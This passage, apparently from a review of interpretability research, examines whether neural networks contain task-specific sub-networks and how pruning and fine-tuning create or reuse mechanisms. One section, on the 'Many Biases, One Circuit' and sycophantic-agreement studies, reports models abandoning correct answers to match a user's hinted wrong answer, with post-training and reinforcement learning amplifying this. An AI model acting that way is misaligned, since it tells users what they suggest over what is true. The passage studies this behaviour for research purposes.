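Ye and colleagues also tested whether the removed weights had a causal effect. Llama-3-8B normally answered a personality questionnaire as an extravert who prefers to plan ahead, and a mask made it answer as an introvert who prefers to stay flexible. They then restored the removed weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring those in one early feed-forward matrix cut the number of "flexible" answers from 15 to 6. It also shifted the scores for the other three traits, so the matrix affected the persona as a whole.

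The experiment shows that removing those weights helped produce the new persona, but not that the full model uses the remaining weights as a separate introvert module. To test that, a researcher would remove the supposed introvert weights from the full model, prompt it to play an introvert, and check that it could still play an extravert. Since the two masks are nearly identical, removing those weights would probably disable both personas.

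Ye and colleagues compared their masks with prompting, retrieval of examples and fine-tuning, and ran all experiments with one random seed. A mask that removes the same share of weights but is based on neutral text would be a useful further control. Removing 60% of a model's weights could change its answers to a personality questionnaire regardless of the text used to choose those weights.

### Why the choice of unit matters

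A result for experts or neurons may not hold for individual weights. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, which only carry signals, while the weights do the computing. Two tasks can use the same neuron but different weights into or out of it, so their neuron masks would overlap without any overlap in their weight masks.

Studying neurons one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In T5, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same share of individually predictive neurons, once the share exceeded 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons in an expert cooperate.

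The separation that Saha and colleagues found in combinations of units in their recurrent networks also exists in language and vision models. In language models, they could disrupt syntax and meaning separately, even though the two relied on overlapping populations of neurons. In vision models, they could also disrupt an image's content and style separately, despite the same kind of overlap.

In the persona study, masks for opposite traits differed more in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks, and restoring most attention layers changed little. In the early experiments on code, attention heads were also more general than feed-forward neurons. Many studies of BERT compare sub-networks made of attention heads, so they may be searching where pretrained models have fewer task-specific parts.

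## Can fine-tuning create specialization that was not there before?

Yes, fine-tuning can make an arbitrary set of attention heads specialize in one language, and further training with a sparsity penalty can separate skills that were entangled in the starting network. But this doesn't mean every sub-network found after fine-tuning arose this way. In the most direct comparison, sub-networks chosen by importance behaved very differently from arbitrary ones.

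### Measuring specialization through training examples

Choenni and colleagues made that comparison using XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in many languages. They fine-tuned it on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), whether two sentences are paraphrases (PAWS-X), and whether an Amazon review is positive or negative (MARC). For each task, they trained one model on 10,000 examples, 2,000 in each of five languages.

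They then estimated which training examples had contributed most to each prediction. Their method, TracIn, compares gradients. If a training example and a test example call for similar changes to the weights, learning from the training example should also lower the loss on the test example. The influence of training example z on test example z′ is

I(z, z′) = Σ_e cos(∇L(z, θ_e), ∇L(z′, θ_e))

where θ_e is the set of weights after epoch e and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

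For each of 500 test examples per language, Choenni and colleagues took the 100 training examples with the highest influence. They measured a sub-network's specialization as the share of these training examples that were in the test language. If language made no difference, the share would be about 20%. The PAWS-X and XNLI training examples are translations of each other, so differences in content between languages can't explain a higher share.

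This measure differs from selectivity, because a German sub-network could rely mostly on German training examples even if removing it from the full model would harm all five languages equally. The study shows which data a sub-network relies on, but not whether the model needs separate parts for each language.

### Language sub-networks after ordinary fine-tuning

Choenni and colleagues searched for each language's mask starting from a model fine-tuned for the task in that language. They then applied the masks to the model fine-tuned on all five languages, without further training. The masks covered only attention heads, so every language still used the same feed-forward blocks.

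Most sub-networks relied 1 to 8 percentage points more on data in their own language than the full model did. The English sub-network for XNLI showed no change. It contained every head in the German and Russian sub-networks for that task, so little distinguished it from them.

The other sub-networks overlapped heavily too. On PAWS-X, the German sub-network kept 102 of the model's 144 heads and the English one kept 88. They shared about 77, for an IoU of 0.68, compared with about 0.49 for random masks of the same sizes. Sometimes a sub-network shifted more towards a related language than towards its own. In the German sub-network for reviews, the share of influential examples in German rose from 33% to 35%, while the English share rose from 17% to 24%.

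To check whether any mask of the same size would have this effect, Choenni and colleagues shuffled the German mask for PAWS-X three times. The real mask raised reliance on German data by 2 points, and none of the shuffled masks raised it. They chose German because its increase was the smallest on that task, which should have made it the easiest for a shuffled mask to match. Still, this is a small difference in one language, and they did not run this control for the other 14 combinations of language and task.

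They also applied the English and Korean masks to German test examples. Both increased the share of Korean among the training examples with the most *negative* influence, by 10 and 8 points, whereas shuffled masks tended to lower it. The masks chosen by importance clearly captured something that the shuffled ones didn't, but part of this could be heads that matter for paraphrasing in any language rather than in a particular one.

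Choenni and colleagues describe this modularity as naturally arising, because nothing in the training encouraged it. But it may not have come from pretraining. Fine-tuning had already changed the weights before they searched for the masks and before they measured influence, and the influence measure depends on checkpoints from fine-tuning. If the masks carried over from models trained on one language to a model trained on five, a likely reason is that all the models inherited some organisation from the same pretrained weights. Another is that the German examples pushed the weights in similar directions in both kinds of training.

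### Fine-tuning inside a sub-network

Choenni and colleagues also used the masks during training. For each batch of German examples, for instance, they switched off the heads outside the German sub-network and updated only the heads inside it. This is a form of sparse fine-tuning, which researchers often use to make a model more modular. Training on one language could still affect another through the heads that their masks shared.

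It improved the accuracy of most sub-networks. The table gives the results for PAWS-X:

| Language | Masks used only at test time | Masks also used in training |
|---|---|---|
| German | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| English | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| Spanish | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| French | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Korean | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Average | 74.8% | 78.4% |

More than half of the average gain came from German. On reviews, the average gain was only about 1 point.

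Sparse fine-tuning did not consistently make the sub-networks more specialized. The Korean sub-network for PAWS-X and the Chinese, French and Spanish sub-networks for reviews became less reliant on data in their own languages. The largest increase in reliance, 6 points, was for French on PAWS-X, the only case where accuracy fell.

When Choenni and colleagues repeated the training on PAWS-X inside shuffled sub-networks, these became far more specialized than the real ones. For the shuffled English sub-network, 97% of the most influential examples were in English, 64 percentage points more than for the full model. But average accuracy across the languages was only about 56%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task.

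An arbitrary set of heads can therefore learn to specialize in a language. If a sub-network is highly specialized after training inside its mask, that is not evidence that those heads were specialized beforehand.

Training inside the original masks produced sub-networks that were about 22 points more accurate, and shared much more between languages, than training inside the shuffled masks. If the original masks had been arbitrary, the results should have been similar. The original masks evidently preserved something useful that the shuffled masks disrupted, although much of it may have been useful for every language.

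Choenni and colleagues suggest that a shuffled sub-network has to learn both the language and the task, and learns first from examples in its own language. It would benefit from other languages only after it had learned most of what it could from those examples. Shuffling also reduces the overlap between masks, so there are fewer heads through which languages can influence each other. The influence scores cover only correct answers, and many of the shuffled sub-networks' correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The 97% figure could come from a network that recognises English but has learned very little about paraphrases.

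Across languages and checkpoints, more specialized sub-networks were less accurate. Choenni and colleagues think this suggests that sparse fine-tuning works by improving sharing between languages. But the correlation includes early checkpoints, when a model has learned little of the task. On PAWS-X, reliance on the test language eventually fell to about 25% during training, so the correlation may partly reflect how long a model had trained.

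These results apply most directly to versions of fine-tune-then-prune that retrain the sub-network after pruning, because retraining with the other heads masked could give almost any set of heads a specialization. They are less relevant when no training follows pruning, since the model then had all its heads available while it learned the task.

### Updating neurons that already respond to a language

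The choice of parts also matters in larger models. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, selected neurons without changing the pretrained weights. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each of 12 languages and scaled these rates to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

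H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the scaled rate for language k. A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active in all 12 has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. They selected highly active neurons with low entropy and then trained only the weights of those neurons, between 0.2% and 1% of the model.

In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, this improved performance in the chosen languages more than training the same number of random neurons or training the whole model. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed, from 63.1 before training to 63.0 after.

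This suggests that some neurons were better places to add knowledge of a language even before fine-tuning. But the random neurons were not a close match, because they were spread evenly across the layers, while most of the language neurons were in the upper layers. The language neurons were also selected for being very active, which may have made them easier to train. A comparison with random neurons matched for layer and activity would show how much of the advantage came from the language neurons' response to a particular language.

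### Specialized models without separate parts

Fine-tuning can also specialize a whole model without giving each language its own neurons. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) describes fine-tuning eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures agreement with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The English-to-Hindi model's score rose from 5.9 to 29.2 on Hindi but fell from 1.8 to 0.3 on Bengali.

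When they compared the neurons that responded selectively to each language before and after fine-tuning, they found no separate sub-networks for the different languages. The fine-tuned models used largely the same neurons, but their upper layers represented the target languages in incompatible ways. Merging the weights of the four models that translated from English therefore worked badly, and the best merged model scored only 9.9 on Hindi. Merging the models that translated *into* English worked much better, scoring 33.5 on Hindi, compared with 37.8 for the specialist Hindi model.

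Comparing masks could miss this kind of specialization, since a mask doesn't record the values of the weights. Conversely, masks from two fine-tuned models may fail to overlap because of something other than fine-tuning on different tasks, such as pressure to use fewer parts.

### How a sparsity penalty separates tasks

A sparsity penalty can turn a weak preference into an exclusive one. Suppose a hidden unit contributes to the outputs for two tasks. Without a penalty, the best weight is 1 for its connection to output A and 0.1 for its connection to output B. Moving a weight w away from its best value w* adds ½(w − w*)² to the loss. An L1 penalty adds λ|w|, so for a positive w* the total is lowest at

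w = w* − λ if w* > λ, otherwise 0

With λ = 0.2, the weight for A becomes 0.8 and the weight for B becomes 0, so the unit now serves only A. An L2 penalty of ½λw² would instead divide both weights by 1 + λ, giving 0.83 and 0.083, so the unit would still serve both tasks in the same proportion as before.

An L1 penalty doesn't remove all sharing. If a unit's best weights for two tasks were 1 and 0.9, the penalty might shrink them to 0.8 and 0.7, and the unit would still serve both tasks. In a real network, removing one connection also changes the best weights for the others.

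The experiments by Shi and colleagues with five arithmetic rules show the same effect in full networks. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 units and a separate group of outputs for each rule. For each weight, they calculated the share p_r of its total importance that belonged to each rule r. With five rules, the concentration score for one weight is

z = (Σ_r p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting for more.

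They trained 30 networks at each penalty strength. The median scores in the deepest hidden layer were:

| Strength of the L1 penalty | Median score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

A weight with 95% of its importance for one rule and 5% for another would score 0.88. The effect levelled off above a strength of 5.

The first hidden layer stayed largely shared. This may be because all five rules use the same pair of numbers, so early features can be useful to several of them. The last hidden layer connects directly to separate outputs, so the penalty can remove a unit's weak connections to the other rules. Shi and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that an L1 penalty can identify the features each task needs if they are not too strongly correlated with other features. The proof doesn't cover the training of a full network.

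Limited resources can have a similar effect without a penalty on the weights. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained networks made of two modules to process two digits. When each module received both digits, the modules specialized mainly if each had too few neurons to recognize both. They did not specialize if the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other.

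In both studies, a single network had to learn all its tasks from scratch with limited resources, whereas fine-tune-then-prune trains on one task at a time. The penalty in the run for task A can make A's sub-network smaller, but nothing in that run discourages overlap with the parts that task B needs. Two separate runs may still use different parts by chance, especially if the network contains near-copies of the same part. The high scores in the arithmetic networks therefore show that sparsity can organise tasks that a network learns together, but we can't use them to predict how far apart two separately trained sub-networks will be.

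Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment slightly closer to fine-tuning, in which they trained on all five rules but gave one rule five times its usual weight in the loss. Emphasising a² or b² improved that rule but made the others worse on average, while emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved all five rules. The sub-networks were more selective when ab or a(a + b) was emphasised than when a² or b² was. Extra weight on one rule therefore improved it at the expense of the others in some cases, without giving it a more separate part of the network.

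Training transformers with sparse weights also makes their sub-networks smaller. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights were zero and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. This shows that a transformer can learn to do simple tasks with very few parts, but not that an ordinary pretrained model already contains such compact circuits or that the circuits for different tasks are separate.

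### Clusters that appear during pruning

In an earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) tested whether pruning organises a network's connections into clusters. They trained small image classifiers, then gradually removed 90% of the weights while training continued. They divided each network's neurons into four clusters and measured how much of the connection weight crossed between clusters.

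In classifiers of handwritten digits, about 50% of a typical cluster's connection weight led to other clusters, compared with about 51% after shuffling the weights within each layer and about 60% in untrained networks. The difference from the shuffled networks was small but fairly consistent. Seven of the ten digit networks were more clustered than all 320 of their shuffled versions, and so were all ten networks trained on pictures of clothing. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, only one was more clustered than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. The paper describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic".

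One experiment bears directly on whether pruning creates structure. The researchers trained networks to memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. The table gives the clustering measure, called the normalized cut, where lower values mean clearer clusters:

| Network | Normalized cut |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.30 to 2.45 |
| After memorising the labels, before pruning | 2.46 |
| After pruning with further training | 1.88 |
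| Pruned network with shuffled weights | 2.01 |

Training alone did not produce clusters. They appeared during pruning, and sparsity alone can't explain them, because the pruned networks were more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves. In another experiment, networks were trained on random labels that they couldn't learn, and pruning made them no more clustered than shuffled networks. The clusters seem to require both pruning and successful learning.

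The networks trained on random labels were as clustered as those trained on clothing, even though random labels have no natural subtasks. Clear clusters in a pruned network are therefore poor evidence that the task has separate parts, or that the network had separate parts before pruning. This finding carries over well to pruning after fine-tuning, because in both cases the network is already trained when pruning begins. However, the networks studied were small, each had only one task, and the measure of clustering covered how they were wired, not what their parts did.

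Two later papers replaced this one and had more mixed results. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) found that pruning reduced the normalized cut in small convolutional networks, but no more than the change in their weights would predict. In fully connected networks, L1 and L2 penalties made the clusters weaker relative to shuffled versions of the networks. So a penalty that concentrates functions in particular weights does not necessarily divide the network's connections into clusters.

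Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters had a function by disabling each one and comparing the damage with that from disabling random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average.

### Moving a skill into fewer neurons

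The clearest example of a procedure creating a separable skill is in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. Six control bits indicated which of 18 other bits to examine, with each control bit assigned its own three. The network had to compute whether the number of ones among the indicated bits was odd or even.

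The networks learned two larger skills, X and Y. For X, the first three control bits were on, so the network had to combine nine bits. For Y, the other three control bits were on, so it had to combine the other nine. The two skills needed entirely different information from the input, which makes this a favourable case for modularity.

Michaud and colleagues ranked the neurons by how much removing each one changed the loss on X, then removed the least important. Accuracy on X fell quickly, but 1,000 more training steps could restore it even after substantial pruning. That is too few steps to learn X from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have preserved part of the original mechanism.

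In many networks, a little training could also partly restore Y, even after pruning had removed as many neurons as possible while preserving X. The neurons needed for X evidently still held part of the mechanism for Y. In other networks, the same pruning removed Y permanently. The networks differed only in width and random seed, so how modular a trained network is may depend partly on chance.

They then took the original trained networks and trained them further on X alone, with a penalty that acts on whole neurons:

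R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

Each group g contains the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty shrinks the weights in a group together, so a neuron that contributes little to X tends to disappear completely. After 10,000 steps, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing X and could not restore Y at any level of pruning.

This experiment is the closest of these to fine-tuning and then pruning. It started with a network that already had two skills, X and Y, trained it on X, and then pruned it. A researcher who saw only the final network would find a small sub-network that performs X and not Y, even when the two skills had been entangled at the start. Training and pruning can therefore produce a clean sub-network that would mislead researchers about the original model.

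However, the final network doesn't contain separate parts for X and Y, because Y is gone. Some of the loss of Y may be ordinary forgetting, since the network trained only on X. Running the same training without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributed. Most fine-tuning doesn't penalize whole neurons, so ordinary fine-tuning followed by pruning may separate skills less thoroughly.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a smaller model for Python code. Further training with the penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worsened its performance. Pruning the original model and then training what was left was more efficient, so they used that method for most of their comparisons.

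The choice of what to prune mattered little in the end. In one comparison, half of the feed-forward neurons and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers were removed, chosen either at random or for having the lowest estimated importance for Python. The model pruned by importance did better at first, but the gap closed with further training. The randomly pruned model reached a loss of 1.301, matching the original loss of about 1.3.

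Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to have distinct sets of Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that their scores could identify. The scores correlated well with the measured effect of removing neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for the dimensions between layers, so choosing those dimensions by score was not much better than choosing them at random. The researchers also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the result doesn't show whether either kind of pruning removed other abilities.

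Random sub-networks did much worse in XLM-R, where the shuffled ones stayed close to chance. The amount of training may explain the difference. XLM-R trained on only 10,000 examples, while the pruned Llama model trained for more than 5,000 steps on Python files. With enough retraining, a poorly chosen sub-network can perform as well as a well-chosen one, as also happens with some sub-networks of BERT.

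## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or strengthen existing ones?

Fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms when the starting model can already do part of the task. Researchers have found larger changes when it does the task badly, or when the training changes how it produces text. A sub-network found after fine-tuning describes the fine-tuned model, and it also shows where to look in the pretrained model if fine-tuning reused a mechanism rather than building a new one.

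### Grafting a few changed weights

Most of the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights may not matter. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the changes that do, using a method called grafting:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained weights θ0 on task t to get θt.
2. Choose a mask m that marks a small set of weights.
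3. Build a model that takes the marked weights from θt and all the others from θ0.
4. Test this model on the task without any further training.

The grafted model has the weights

m ⊙ θt + (1 − m) ⊙ θ0

A mask of 0, 1, 0 takes only the second weight from the fine-tuned model, so if the pretrained weights are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 and the fine-tuned weights are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the grafted weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. Panigrahi and colleagues found the mask by starting with the weights that had moved furthest during fine-tuning, then adjusting the selection with 100 steps of gradient descent on the task.

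The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT. With the larger training sets, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) preserved over 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. That percentage slightly overstates how much performance was preserved, because guessing already earns part of the score. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a passage answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned one 88.0%. The graft therefore kept about 91% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing.

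The result depended partly on the search for the mask. Grafting the weights that had changed most, without the search, was much less effective when the region was this small. Since a mask search can find working networks even among random weights, a useful control would run the same search over random weight changes of the same size as those from fine-tuning.

A small graft is also partly a product of the training method. Small grafts worked after training with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not after training on one task with AdamW, a widely used alternative. They worked again with AdamW when Panigrahi and colleagues added an L1 penalty on how far the weights moved from θ0.

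Even a perfect graft locates only the change made by fine-tuning, not the whole ability. Suppose a model computes w2 · w1 · x and should output x. The pretrained model has w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.1, and fine-tuning raises w2 to 1. Grafting w2 alone recovers the entire gain. The model needs w1 just as much, but w1 is missing from the graft only because its pretrained value was already right.

Panigrahi and colleagues saw the same dependence on pretrained weights in RoBERTa. When they set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model lost the skill even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. So the 0.01% of weights used in grafting cannot do the task alone. Unlike mask transfer, grafting keeps the fine-tuned values.

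They then trained one model on eight datasets together and searched for a graft for each dataset. The grafts overlapped little, and each one helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones. Both results are consistent with modularity, but regions this small would overlap little even by chance. The eight tasks could also share most of the pretrained weights, since every grafted model contains nearly all of them.

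### A circuit that grew

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*) compared a model's mechanism for entity tracking before and after fine-tuning. Entity tracking means keeping track of what a text says about each object. Each prompt said what was in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and the model had to name the object in one of them. Random guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

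One study found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that, with all the feed-forward blocks left in place, did the task as well as the whole model. It then kept the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and fixed all the other heads at their average activations.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
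| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit accounted for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit also did better than the whole of Llama-7B.

But when Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones. Fine-tuning kept the mechanism but expanded it to more than twice as many heads. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned model would greatly overestimate how much of Llama-7B the task used.

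Some heads in the circuit find the position of the right object, others pass that position along, and a final group copies the object at that position. To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues gave both models the same prompt and inserted activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, a technique called cross-model activation patching. Inserting the final group's outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Since these heads come last, their outputs also carry any improvement from earlier steps, so this result doesn't show which step improved. It does show that the rest of Llama-7B could use the fine-tuned signals, so the two models still represented the objects in a compatible way.

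### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with models whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled programs directly into the weights of some transformers and trained others on strings from artificial grammars. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count how often the letter "a" appeared in a string, with varying amounts of training on counting "b", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In many of the fine-tuning strings, "b" appeared exactly once more than "a", so the model could get the right answer for those strings by counting the "a"s and adding one.

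Models with little practice at counting "b" tended to learn this shortcut, and they failed on strings without the pattern. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper. A search that only chooses a few neurons to remove is unlikely to have rebuilt the ability to count "a", so the model very probably still had it.

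A fine-tuned model can therefore fail at a task while keeping most of the mechanism for it.

The same researchers taught small language models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a twist. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model's share rose to 56% and the control's to 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. However, all six versions of the fine-tuned model wrote twists more often than the control after those 30 steps.

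Fine-tuning changed the original mechanism in some conditions. In the compiled models, attention moved from "a" to "b" only when the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was absent from the data. So fine-tuning is most likely to add only a wrapper around the original mechanism when the learning rate is low and an existing ability nearly solves the new task.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a similar case in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When the name and description conflicted, one fine-tuned version followed the name 59% of the time, while a version trained with randomised names did so only 11% of the time. But when the second version's attention to the descriptions was blocked, it followed the name 56% to 58% of the time. The second version still had the path that processes names, but the path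 that processes descriptions normally overrode it.

### Several biases, the same heads

Researchers have recently followed such mechanisms through post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The four main kinds of hint were a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

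In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had switched, pooled over all four kinds of hint. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two of these three models, heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by that kind. The effect was more spread out in a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B.

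Gupta and colleagues then tested whether post-training had built these heads' behaviour. They copied the heads' query and output weights from the pretrained model into the post-trained one, and this barely changed how often the post-trained model gave in. The result rules out those weights as the source of the difference, but the heads still received their inputs from the other post-trained layers.

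Most pretrained models also switched their answers to match hints when given the questions as plain text. They seemed to do so less in chat format mainly because they rarely answered correctly in that format. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, produced the behaviour in chat format. Resetting eight attention heads identified in Meta's own assistant version of the model undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Such a small amount of unrelated training is unlikely to have built the mechanism.

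A final stage of reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour.

The first controls for Tulu failed the researchers' preset criterion because some random layer sets had a similar effect. Those sets included a layer that turned out to contain the circuit's main output head. In a second round that excluded the circuit's layers, all 20 random sets for each model moved the behaviour by less than 30% of the difference. The circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers, so these results apply mostly to multiple-choice answers.

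*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports part of this account. It compares the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its assistant version and finds that post-training amplifies the components that carry a user's stated opinion but hardly changes those that retrieve the answer.

The training method seems to have less effect than one might expect on which heads a model uses to follow a passage. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and tested whether the copies followed a passage that contradicted what they had memorised. In six of the copies, they removed each of the 336 heads in turn to find the eight most important. At least seven of the eight were always the same as in the starting model, whereas none were for a memory task.

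The match is not very informative for the copies trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, because their behaviour barely changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, is a stronger test because the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 59% to 96% on one benchmark. It still preserved seven of the eight heads.

Gupta and Gupta also found a direction in the starting model's activations that distinguished following the passage from relying on memory. Subtracting it from the trained models removed most of the gain, but adding it to the starting model recovered only 35% of the gain from preference training. A stronger signal in that direction therefore can't account for the whole gain. Their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that the heads came from pretraining.

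### Evidence for new mechanisms

Most of these studies chose tasks that the starting model could partly do, which makes reuse of existing mechanisms more likely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that they initially did badly. In Pythia-1.4B, the heads and feed-forward blocks in the circuit stayed largely the same, but the important connections between them changed two to three times as much as the heads and blocks did. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises connections into a new circuit.

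A mask over whole heads would miss this, so "new" and "reused" can both fairly describe the same model at different levels of detail. A connection also counts as new in the rate of change if its importance score rises above a cutoff, so a slightly strengthened connection can look like an added one.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) has the same problem. It reports that training on worked solutions creates many new attention heads for reasoning, counting a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's. But the prompts used to find the two circuits also differed, since each was written in the style of its own model, so some heads may count as new only because they respond to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

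Park and colleagues' ablation results are mixed. Disabling about ten of the heads that appeared during supervised training often reduced benchmark scores to near zero, so the trained model needed them, though they may have had a function before training too. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions, disabling the new heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 30.0% to 26.6%, which is about one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. They also found that GRPO, unlike supervised training, mostly made small changes to existing pathways.

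A larger change in training can reorganise more of the model. Kong, Lee and Jo (*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) studied two language models that other researchers had converted from left-to-right writing to filling in masked words in any order. They compared the 1,000 most important connections for each task before and after the conversion. On a task of identifying the right person in a short story, the overlap was 0.19 for one model and 0.09 for the other. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead, it was 0.01 and 0.03, and the important connections moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5. Most of the top connections changed even on the first kind of task, which Kong and colleagues describe as largely preserving the old pathways.

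Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest example of a new procedure in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that were correctly formatted and ended in the right symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit. During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine several rules into one valid step, a kind of step that did not appear in the pretraining data. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model found no solutions in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16.

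Still, the new steps combined rules that the pretrained model had already learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues also examined the model's written steps but not its internal parts, so the new procedure may use circuits that existed before fine-tuning.

Splitting a fine-tuned model into an old part and a new part doesn't settle the question either. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proves that each layer of any fine-tuned transformer can be written exactly as the pretrained layer's output plus a remainder. The remainder exists whether fine-tuning built a new circuit or strengthened an old one.

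### Finding, recovering and training a gain

*Specialist Mediators* applies cross-model patching to whole models instead of a known circuit. Asiaee runs the base model and the fine-tuned specialist on the same input, then replaces the activations of a set of components S in the base with those from the specialist. If score(S) is the patched model's average score on the task, the share of the gain that S recovers is

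recovery(S) = (score(S) − score(base)) / (score(specialist) − score(base))

The score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer. A recovery of 1 means the patched model scores as well as the specialist, and recovery can exceed 1. If fine-tuning changed only a few components and the patch covers all of them, the patched model matches the specialist exactly. Dense fine-tuning usually changes far more components, so recovery has to be measured.

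Asiaee first tested the method on models in which the correct components were known. In a small transformer with 16 heads, fine-tuning changed only three. Three other heads were decoys whose activations changed a lot but barely affected the output. Choosing the heads with the largest activation changes gave an average overlap (IoU) of 0.48 with the correct set, while choosing heads by patching them one at a time gave 0.80. In a simpler linear model, the figures were 0.39 and 1.00. So the method can usually find the right components, and the size of an activation change is a poor guide to its importance.

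The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 attention heads and 24 feed-forward blocks. Asiaee fine-tuned it separately on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA), then ranked the components by how much each recovered.

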